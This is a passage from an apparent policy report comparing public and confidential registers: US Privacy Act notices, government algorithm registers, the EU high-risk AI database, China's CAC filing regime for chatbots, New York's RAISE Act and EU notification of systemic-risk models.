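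Tobin suggests that CalPrivacy publish the totals for each code, which would cost little and show how often brokers find nobody. In *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), journalists at The Markup asked readers to help test whether brokers comply. From January 2028, brokers will have to undergo an independent audit every three years. Under the draft rules, auditors would examine deletion logs, test the deletion systems and interview staff.

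## Who reads a public register

Researchers could test how California's data brokers treat people because the state publishes its register. An authority with few inspectors gains a lot when outsiders also check filers. A citizen knows how an organisation has treated her, a journalist can spend a month on one odd entry, and a company knows its trade well enough to notice when a competitor's entry is missing or false.

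Public scrutiny of a register only works if the entries are specific enough for an outsider to act on. If a university says it uses personal data for "education", nobody can show that the entry is wrong. Readers also need a reason to look, such as having just lost a benefit, and most people don't have one. A reader who finds something wrong then needs a remedy, such as a complaint that officials must answer or a right to sue. Europe's notification registers had vague entries and very few readers, and by 2011 the data protection authorities doubted that registers were a good way to inform individuals. Registers of what governments do with data and algorithms have a longer and more varied record.

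### Notices under the Privacy Act

Since 1975, the Privacy Act of 1974 has required American federal agencies to publish a notice describing each "system of records" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A system of records is a collection from which staff retrieve information by a person's name or number.

In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia listed the nine parts of the notice an agency must publish about a system of records. The agency must give the system's name and location, the kinds of people and records in it, and the sources of the records. It must describe how it stores, protects and disposes of the records, and list every "routine use", a disclosure outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one the records were collected for. It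 must also give the responsible official's address and explain how people can find out whether they are in the system, see their record or dispute it. The agency must give the public 30 days to comment before any new use of the data.

For an outsider, the most valuable part of a US Privacy Act notice is the list of routine uses, because an agency that sends data to anyone not on the list has broken a specific public commitment. The EU's 1995 form did not require sources or storage periods, which the US notice includes.

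Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), have checked the notices several times. In a 1978 review of 28 locations, they found three systems for which agencies had never published a notice, when the whole government had 6,753 systems. For *Privacy Act System Notices* (1987), GAO drew 53 notices at random from eight agencies and asked the officials in charge about each. Twenty-nine were out of date. Ten described systems that the agency had wholly or partly destroyed, and twelve had small errors such as an old address. The other seven were more serious because the agencies had changed the systems without telling the public. For example, the Forest Service gave the Department of the Interior a yearly list of pilots who had committed safety violations, although its notice mentioned no such sharing and the list's manager had reported in March 1986 that the notice was current.

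GAO warned that its sample of published notices was too small to represent the government as a whole, and such a sample also misses any system without a notice. GAO's *Privacy Act* (2003) surveyed 25 agencies, which said they had published notices for an estimated 89 per cent of their 2,400 systems, leaving about 260 without one. The agencies said they had checked whether 79 per cent of the notices were still accurate. GAO asked for proof of the agencies' answers only in a sample of cases.

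Agencies made most of the corrections when someone ordered them to look. President Clinton did so in 1998, and 72 agencies then found 131 systems that they had not properly identified, revised 457 and deleted 288 that they no longer needed. He had also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the act, to summarise the results, but it never did. OMB had one person working full time on the Privacy Act, and that person's duties included reviewing draft notices, answering agencies' questions and following court cases.

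In 2008 GAO asked privacy officials and outside experts how useful the notices were. Officials often said that the notices mainly served legal compliance, and admitted that the descriptions might not be much use to the general public. They doubted that the Federal Register reached many people besides federal officials and advocacy groups, and its website offered no easy way to tell which notices were current. Ordinary people also seldom have a reason to search it, since half of the systems in the 2003 survey covered about 3,500 people or fewer.

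Those who do read the notices tend to be organisations with a stake in the data. The Association of Public Data Users' *SORN Review Guide* (April 2026) teaches outsiders how to interpret a "system of records notice" and comment on it, and suggests that states and recipients of federal grants might want to know how the government uses their data. That such readers still need a guide after fifty years suggests that agencies write the notices unclearly.

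### A missing notice in court

Advocacy groups used the notices in a lawsuit over SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system that officials use to check people's immigration status. On 22 May 2025, before any agency had published a notice, the department launched an expanded version. It could now search Social Security records, covered citizens born in the United States, and let states check whole lists of voters at once.

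The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September. The department published a notice on 31 October, five months after the launch, and the Social Security Administration published its own on 12 November. The department invited comments until 1 December, but the changes to the system took effect immediately, and the new routine uses took effect on 1 December regardless of the comments.

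The old notices mattered as much as the late ones. The department had published at least eight notices for SAVE, so it could hardly argue that the act didn't apply. The 2020 notice also gave the judge a baseline for working out what had changed, and the plaintiffs rewrote their complaint around the changes described in the late notices. They hadn't needed a notice to learn about the expansion, since the department had announced it. Once in court, they obtained internal papers from July and September 2025 in which staff had marked the change as "not in compliance" with the act.

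Judge Sooknanan set the expanded system aside on 22 June 2026. By then states had run their voter rolls through it and cancelled the registrations of some citizens it had wrongly flagged. On 25 September the U.S. Supreme Court put her order on hold in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), by six votes to three according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The majority thought a 1996 immigration law, which bars restrictions on sharing citizenship information with the department "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, probably overrides the Privacy Act here. The government can therefore keep using the system while the appeal continues.

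The plaintiffs had specific notices to compare, a strong reason to read them and a right to sue. They still got a notice five months late and a ruling that lasted three months. The right to sue depended on finding someone the system was likely to harm, in this case a naturalised citizen in Louisiana whose Social Security record was out of date. It would be much harder to find someone who could show that a frontier developer's failure to register a model had injured her. An AI registry that relies on outsiders would probably need to let anyone complain and oblige the office to reply.

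### Lists of government algorithms

Several governments now publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. Unlike Privacy Act notices, the entries are usually web pages that people can search by topic. The Dutch register is the largest of these discussed here. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, and 513 organisations had joined by June.

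One entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register covers an algorithm from the health care inspectorate. New care providers fill in a form, and a decision tree applies a fixed series of questions to their answers to help staff decide which providers to look at first. The entry also gives the type of impact assessment and whether the algorithm is in use. A small clinic owner who wonders why the inspectorate has written to her could learn something about the reason from this entry, and would know which public body to ask.

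The Dutch can also measure gaps in their register, because each organisation makes an internal inventory of its algorithms and decides which ones belong there before publishing descriptions. In a letter to parliament, the government reported that the tax authority had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms and dealt with 39 of them, in 35 entries because it grouped some together. Customs had identified 48 and published them all. Readers can see from these figures that the tax authority was less than half finished, but not how many algorithms either body had overlooked, because each body's own staff compiled its inventory.

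Members of the Dutch parliament have been the register's most effective readers. They passed several motions about how slowly it was filling up, and the ministries then promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, as the government acknowledged in another letter. The members wanted the register to be complete and could question the ministers responsible.

Britain requires central government bodies to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments committed to publishing records of all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. They met that target by the end of the year, when the total stood at 125 records. The target didn't cover unidentified tools or the public bodies attached to departments.

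US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, which Congress later turned into law. The Department of Defense is exempt, and agencies leave out classified and sensitive uses. Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024 (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Only about half of the 2025 uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). The rest were planned, in development or retired.

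The total is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the increase. NASA's total had dropped the year before because the reporting guidance clarified what counted as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told the news site FedScoop that the overall growth probably reflected both better reporting and more AI, as well as NASA's increase.

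| Register | Entries | Who checked for gaps | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,421 (April 2026) | Each organisation, against its own inventory | Tax authority had dealt with 39 of 84, customs with 48 of 48 |
| Britain | 125 | Departments, against tools identified by March 2025 | All published |
| United States | 3,611 (for 2025) | GAO, in an earlier audit of 23 agencies | 15 had to add required information and check their data |

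The American check in the table is the only one by an outside body. GAO compared the agencies' lists with the official guidance, so it could find missing details but not necessarily missing systems. Agencies sometimes admit to gaps, as the Justice Department did when it said that its 2025 inventory was incomplete, MeriTalk reported. None of the FBI's nine "high-impact" uses had finished the impact assessment due by April 2026. Outsiders could see this because the inventory has a separate field for assessments, and a journalist reported it.

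Otherwise, the main users have been people compiling statistics. GAO checked the lists for duplicates, asked agencies to confirm which entries qualified, and found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Brookings calculated that 54 per cent of the Justice Department's listed uses support law enforcement. These figures are useful, but they don't help someone challenge a decision that an algorithm made about her. Many entries couldn't support such a challenge anyway. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) consists of tasks such as drafting documents with Microsoft's Copilot, with "1-100" users for each.

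Compulsory publication does not guarantee readable entries. Australian agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or contained little information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

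Outsiders can also make their own lists. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), an international survey of such registers, includes some published by universities and civil society organisations. Arriagada and Garrido (2024), who work at the university that runs one of them, Chile's Algoritmos Públicos, present it as a case study in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*. An independent list would be a better check on an official register than the agency's own inventory, because it is less likely to omit the same systems.

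### The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends public registration to private companies. It treats AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Under Article 49, a company that supplies such a system must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for the database and requires most of it to be public and searchable. Because the duty to register depends on a system's intended use, a general-purpose frontier model does not have to be registered in its own right.

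A supplier must give its contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a short account of the data the system uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether it has been withdrawn. The supplier also files the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the law. Someone comparing an employer's use of a hiring tool with the instructions could find that it doesn't match what the supplier promised.

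A person whose bank turns her down for credit may not know which tool to look up. Public authorities must register that they use a high-risk system, but most private users do not have to. She could read about every credit-scoring product on the market without learning which one her bank had used. The Dutch register is more useful here because each entry belongs to the organisation that uses the algorithm.

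Suppliers of biometric, policing and migration systems for law enforcement, asylum or border control register them in a closed section, with fewer details, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The secrecy is understandable, since smugglers would want to know how a border system picks people out. But it also shuts out asylum seekers, suspects and their lawyers, who have the strongest reasons to look. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go on national lists instead.

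The main dispute has been about systems that their suppliers judge harmless. Article 6(3) lets a supplier decide that a system on the sensitive list isn't high-risk, for example because it only prepares work that a person then completes. The 2024 act still made the supplier register the system and summarise the reasons for the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement in its simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) marks the proposed deletions in the text. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust.

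The objection was sound. Suppose that 100 hiring tools are on sale and 40 are in the database as high-risk. If suppliers don't have to register exempt tools, each of the other 60 could be either exempt or illegally unregistered, and an inspector has to investigate all of them to find out. If suppliers do have to register exempt tools, and 50 of the 60 are in the database as exempt, the inspector has to ask about only the ten unregistered tools and check 50 written explanations. To register an exempt tool, a supplier fills in one short form about a decision it has to make anyway.

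Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep suppliers' duty to register, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the member states adopted the final text on 29 June. According to Paul, Weiss, it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, and it is now in force. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on data protection, which is still under negotiation.

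The final text also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the ones Article 49 covers, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. So there is no record yet of who reads the most ambitious public register of AI systems.

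### Trade secrets, security and a two-part file

For frontier AI, the case against publication is stronger than it was for payroll files. If a developer had to publish the compute, site and start date of its next training run, rivals could work out its schedule and estimate its budget. Foreign spies and saboteurs would learn which building to target. Detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, might be useful to someone who wanted to misuse the model.

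Publication can also make filings worse. A company and its lawyers have reason to keep a filing uninformative when they know competitors and critics will read it. The federal privacy officials who described notices as a matter of legal compliance were not hiding trade secrets, but they still wrote text that the public could hardly use.

Some of the best-informed readers of a frontier AI register would be the developers' own staff. An engineer can immediately spot a wrong compute figure if it is published, but may never see it if it is filed confidentially. Publication also lets outsiders check the registry itself. When filings are secret, they cannot tell whether officials read them, and unread filings were a chronic weakness of the old data protection regimes.

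Governments have dealt with this conflict by splitting the entry. In 2008 GAO recommended that Congress consider "layered" privacy notices, with a short summary of the main facts above the full legal text. Britain's algorithm standard similarly has a plain-language tier for the public, a detailed one for experts and a procedure for protecting sensitive information, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Both tiers are public, so they make entries easier to read but do little to keep information secret. The EU database also has a closed section for some users, and New York will publish developers' names without their contact details.

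A frontier AI registry could combine the two approaches. A short public entry would list the developer's name, the model's name, the filing date, and whether the developer had completed each required test. A confidential file would hold the amount of compute, the site, the dates and the test results. Because the public entry would consist of names, dates and yes-or-no answers, the developer would have little room for stock phrases.

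Filers may label everything confidential. Lawmakers can limit this by specifying in the law which fields are public, requiring developers to apply for exceptions, and having each entry show any exception granted. The office should also mark withheld answers so that readers can tell them from blanks.

Someone independent also needs access to the part of a registry that is closed to the public. GAO's auditors found the Forest Service's undisclosed sharing in 1987 because they could question the person who ran the list, which no reader of the Federal Register could have done. An auditor with the same access to an AI registry could compare a sample of confidential files with the companies' own records and publish the error rate without revealing any file.

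The registry could also use hashing, the technique that California uses for deletion requests, to prove that nobody has altered a file. On the day of filing, it would publish a code computed from the whole confidential document, with a long random number added so that outsiders couldn't guess the contents. If the document came out years later in a court case, anyone could recompute the code and check whether it matched.

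## Registration as a condition of launch: China's algorithm and AI service filings

China keeps the largest register of AI services, and officials are its main readers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires companies to file their recommendation algorithms and their public chatbots, image generators and similar services, but publishes little of what they submit. A company cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot until the CAC accepts its filing. No other country uses a register of AI products in this way.

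### Two filings for one chatbot

The first duty took effect in March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", terms the rules do not define. In practice, officials apply them to every AI service open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers.

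In January 2023 further rules extended the duty to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, voices, images and video. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that both the company that runs such a service and the company that supplies the technology must file. Baidu therefore has two filings for its Ernie model, one for its public app and website and one for products it sells to businesses.

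On paper, the 2022 rules require only a notification, which a company must file within ten working days after launch. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and otherwise refer back to the 2022 procedure. In practice, the CAC added a second, much tougher filing for generative AI. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 and describes this filing in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. One lawyer said that practice had come first and that formal rules might follow.

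Since 9 November 2026, companies have submitted all these filings through one website, according to the CAC (国家网信办) notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

### From the first form to the published number

The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out what a company must do to launch a chatbot using a model it trained itself. The algorithm filing usually comes first. Officials check the company's identity, and the company then submits a signed undertaking, an account of who is responsible for the algorithm, a self-assessment and a short text for publication. Bit Wise's sources called this stage largely a formality.

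The second filing has five steps:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC.
2. It assesses its own model and writes a safety report. It adds its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It gives officials access to the model through two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filter switched on and one with it off.
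4. The provincial office reads the papers and tests the chatbot. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model and tries again.
5. The CAC's national office reviews the papers again and makes its own technical assessment. It then issues a number and publishes it, or the company has to start the filing again.

The two accounts are a clever feature. A chatbot may avoid a banned subject because of its training or because a filter blocks the question, and officials can tell which only by testing it with the filter off. A registry that tested frontier models for dangerous abilities would need the same access, because a user who gets around the filter is dealing directly with the underlying model.

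*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, gives companies a rough guide to what to test for. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as separatism, terrorism, pornography and inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of copyright and privacy, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

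A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must be free of all 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to touch on China's political system, history and national heroes, presumably so that companies can't pass by making their chatbots refuse every delicate subject.

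Because the pass mark is an average, a model can pass despite rare failures. With exactly 2,000 questions, it could give 200 bad answers and still pass. The minimum for each political or discrimination risk is 50 questions, so a model that failed all 50 on one risk and no others would score 97.5 per cent. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a frontier model that explained 50 times how to make a nerve agent would be unsafe however well it answered the other questions. Officials' own tests may be stricter. Bit Wise found no official account of them, and some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced them to other agencies.

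A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler process. It registers with the local office, without a safety report, and gets a different kind of number. Many companies may not realise they must register at all. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, the lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) write that the question of whether a firm can launch as soon as it has connected a model is often underestimated. Once the product is live, the company must display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

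### Counts, waiting times and refusals

The CAC and its local offices count full filings separately from the lighter registrations. The totals in the table come from Bit Wise for 2024, Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert for February 2026, and the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

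| Up to | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| March 2025 | 346 | No figure |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The older algorithm register is larger. By November 2025 it had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and nearly 88 per cent of them concerned generative AI (Pi and colleagues). Fear of the law does not explain all of this growth. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to a million yuan for each registered algorithm, so a small firm may file mainly for the subsidy.

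In September and October 2026 the CAC accepted 133 new services, while local offices registered 224 apps. The only figure for how long approval takes comes from Beijing, where officials said in February that they had cut the average to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That average may exclude the time companies spend preparing. If two months were typical nationwide, officials would be reviewing about 133 eventually successful applications at any moment. That caseload is small by the standards of the Swedish licensing office in the 1970s, but each case involves hands-on testing. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models.

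The CAC does not publish refusals. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that the country had 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. At most, then, about 168 models could have been delayed or silently refused. The number is perhaps only about 108, because research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them. Companies with the remaining unfiled models may not have applied yet.

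### A filing that works as a licence

Scholars disagree about whether this process is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews and the Guangzhou guide support Sheehan's description for public generative AI, though Zhang's fits the ordinary algorithm filing better.

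If officials can keep a product off the market by not accepting a filing, the filing works as a licence. The label still matters because it can affect whether an applicant can appeal. In Sweden, the Reader's Digest branch appealed a refusal to a minister, but a Chinese company that officials have asked to adjust its model for the fifth time may have no decision to appeal. An AI registry with a power to refuse would be fairer if the law set out that power, the grounds for refusal and a deadline, and required officials to publish the number of refusals.

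### App stores as inspectors

The CAC doesn't have to find every unfiled service, because companies that distribute apps do some of the checking. Two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 apps from its Chinese store, the South China Morning Post reported. Most sold access to ChatGPT or were similar to it. Apple told their developers that such services needed a licence from the industry ministry, according to Gizmodo. Apple also removed Spark, a chatbot from the large Chinese firm iFlytek, but it returned the next morning after what the company called an update.

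Some app stores have since asked for an algorithm registration number before they list a new app (Pi and colleagues). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that stores must now verify compliance before listing an AI service, and that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. Companies also risk fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against those responsible. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) explains that the CAC can order changes to foreign services or have access to them from China cut off.

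An app developer in China has to go through an app store, which has a lot to lose by breaking the rules, and the authority needs to watch only a few stores. California's data broker register has no such check, since the brokers' customers don't have to consult it. China's method is weaker for products that companies sell directly to one another or offer on a website.

Some proposals for registries outside China would go further and let firms use only registered models. China already comes close to this for public apps, which have to name the filed model they run on. Extending the rule to firms' internal use would give every business a reason to ask its supplier for the model's registration number. It would also require a way to check that the model on a firm's servers is the registered one and not a modified copy, which a number on a web page can't prove.

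### What officials can learn from the file

The public sees very little of a filing. The CAC usually publishes the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its purpose and a filing number, with a short explanation of how the algorithm works. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, give the example of the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. Weibo described the list as a sum of how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, multiplied by a measure of interaction, which an outsider could have guessed. Until this November, readers also had to download the lists of filings as Word documents. They can now search by company, filing name or number, according to *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

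The confidential file contains far more information. From screenshots in the registry's user manual, Sheehan and Du worked out that companies had to name each training dataset and its source, say whether the algorithm used biometric data, and upload a security self-assessment. Pi and colleagues also list model architecture, monthly active users and protections for young people. Companies do not seem to hand over their code.

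It is disputed whether officials understand these files. Sheehan and Du doubted it, citing a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in simplified language and metaphors. But they also thought that officials who had known almost nothing about the industry would learn what to ask next. Pi and colleagues are impressed by the forms, which differ for seven types of algorithm, but they are unsure whether the authorities can verify the answers, and they could not observe the reviewers at work.

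Sheehan and Du wrote before officials began testing chatbots. Testing requires less expertise than reading a technical file, since anyone can see whether a chatbot has insulted the Party. Officials therefore probably know a good deal about how these products answer sensitive questions, but rely on what companies tell them for the rest. No published evidence shows that a reviewer has found a technical flaw in a model by reading its file.

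The register does show who offers what. In the algorithm register, 76 per cent of organisations have only one entry, while Tencent has 33 and ByteDance 23. Generative AI filings are also concentrated. Guangdong province had 195 by September, nearly a fifth of the national total (羊城晚报's *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度”* (2026)). The AI company DeepSeek appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. Officials had its name and a description of its algorithm, but they could hardly have predicted from the entry how good its next model would be.

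The system's clearest effect is control over what chatbots say. Companies train their models, choose data and block keywords to pass tests that put political content first, and Bit Wise's sources all agreed that content was the officials' main concern. The national standard also calls for broader safety work, including checking for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watching for malicious inputs and limiting children's use. The CAC has also added new duties to the existing process. According to Chambers, for example, companion chatbots that imitate people need a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as a million registered users.

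But none of the 31 risks specifically covers a model helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or deceiving its developers. Officials may well treat weapons advice as a danger to national security. The standard does not require companies to measure how much help their models could give.

### What escapes the filing

The duty to file applies only to services offered to the public. The 2023 measures do not cover internal research and use, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it on its own premises without filing.

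Updates are another gap. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, yet the CAC recorded only one changed entry in September and October 2026, when its list already had more than 1,100 generative AI services. Developers must have altered many more models than that, so the most likely explanation is that an entry describes a service rather than a version of its model. In November, 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) linked to a report that Apple's AI service had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops, which is a change in where people use it. When the model itself changes, the national standard relies on the company to repeat its own safety assessment, so officials may have tested a model quite different from the one now in use.

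The filing system is poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because its tests assess what a model writes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese rules cover training data, models and their output, but agents "not at all". It adds that providers are still liable for what their services do.

China's filing rules only partly cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that offers such a model to the Chinese public as a chatbot has to file like any other, and an app built on a filed model has to register. A person who downloads the parameters and runs the model at home does not have to file, because she isn't offering a service. She can also retrain the model to answer questions that it refused in the official tests, and the CAC's number provides no information about her copy.

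## Registering developers and models: New York, the EU, Congress and the proposals

China requires filing only for services that the public can use, so a laboratory that keeps its model to itself has nothing to file. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts the duty on the company. From 1 January 2027, a large developer will need a registry entry before it may develop or run a frontier model in the state, even if it never sells access.

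### New York's register of developers

New York requires a company to register if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's frontier AI law uses the same thresholds but does not require registration.

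A laboratory that trains models with investors' money and has almost no customers would not have to register. It would still have to publish a report on each frontier model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents, because those duties apply to frontier developers of any size. State officials could therefore first hear from such a company during an emergency.

Section 1428 in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what a developer's statement must contain. None of the items concerns models, and the longest concerns owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, the developer names only owners of 50 per cent or more. A private laboratory with eight investors holding at least 5 per cent each would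 list all eight, but after going public it would probably list none. US securities law already makes most large shareholders of listed companies declare their stakes, so officials could look those up, but the owners of a developer listed abroad might be harder to trace.

Officials can probably require more information in the statement without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may write regulations that add reporting or publication duties, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The office could presumably ask for the name of each model or the compute behind it, though a developer's lawyers might argue that it can require only the contents listed in the section. Governor Kathy Hochul has raised bigger ideas, such as requiring an AI "kill switch", as Spangler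 (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

Developers send the office the more informative documents separately. Every three months, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

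The public will see neither document, because the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports and the office must restrict the internal-use summaries to authorised staff. From January 2028 the office will report on incidents to the governor and legislature in anonymous, aggregated form. Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers, since anyone who follows the news may guess which company had an incident. A cautious office may respond by writing very little.

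The office can share what it receives with other agencies. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests doing so through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to try this because its office is part of the Department of Financial Services. California and Illinois also have frontier AI laws (compared with New York's in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so officials in one state could notice a developer that had reported in another but not in their own. Two campaign groups had to make that comparison for data brokers.

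The penalty for not registering is small. At $1,000 a day, which the office can impose only after notice and a hearing, it comes to $365,000 for a full year, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and failing to file the statement counts as a violation. Private citizens cannot sue. A large developer's main reason to register is probably that its lawyers, investors and corporate customers would not accept its operating unlawfully when the form takes only an afternoon to complete.

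New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) had made its first full-time hire only in September. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's announcement of the portal did not name any company that the law covers. The public has no official list of registered developers before 1 January, when the state's duty to publish one takes effect with the rest of the section.

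One official could easily read all the statements, since ten developers renewing every two years would send about five a year, plus updates. The same ten would also send forty internal-use summaries a year, and judging whether a company has underestimated what its model might do takes staff who understand such models. New York can pay for these staff because it may charge developers for the cost of administering the whole act.

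### The EU's notice of a large model

The EU's AI Act requires filings for individual models. Under Article 52, a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission within two weeks, regardless of the company's revenue. This is separate from the EU database of high-risk systems. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's figure.

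The two weeks run from the day the model meets the condition or from the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The second date matters more. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier, running at full speed, would pass 10^25 operations after about 28 hours and finish a run of 10^26 in under twelve days. If the two weeks started only at 10^25, the company could finish the run before its notice was due. But a company that has booked the chips for such a run knows in advance that the model will pass the threshold, so it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of making the plan. In practice the Commission can learn about a model before it exists, and New York's statement does not make that possible.

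The notice must include information showing that the condition is met. Notification does not stop the provider from training or selling the model, but the provider must then also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A provider can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notice that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally does not present systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. This route should become more useful as models improve. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would be at twice the threshold but might be well behind the best models, and it could submit benchmark results to show this. The company bears the burden of making this case, the reverse of consultation under the GDPR.

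Even if a provider has not filed a notice, the Commission can designate its model, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The duty took effect in August 2025. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers from August 2026, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and even €15 million is many times what New York can charge.

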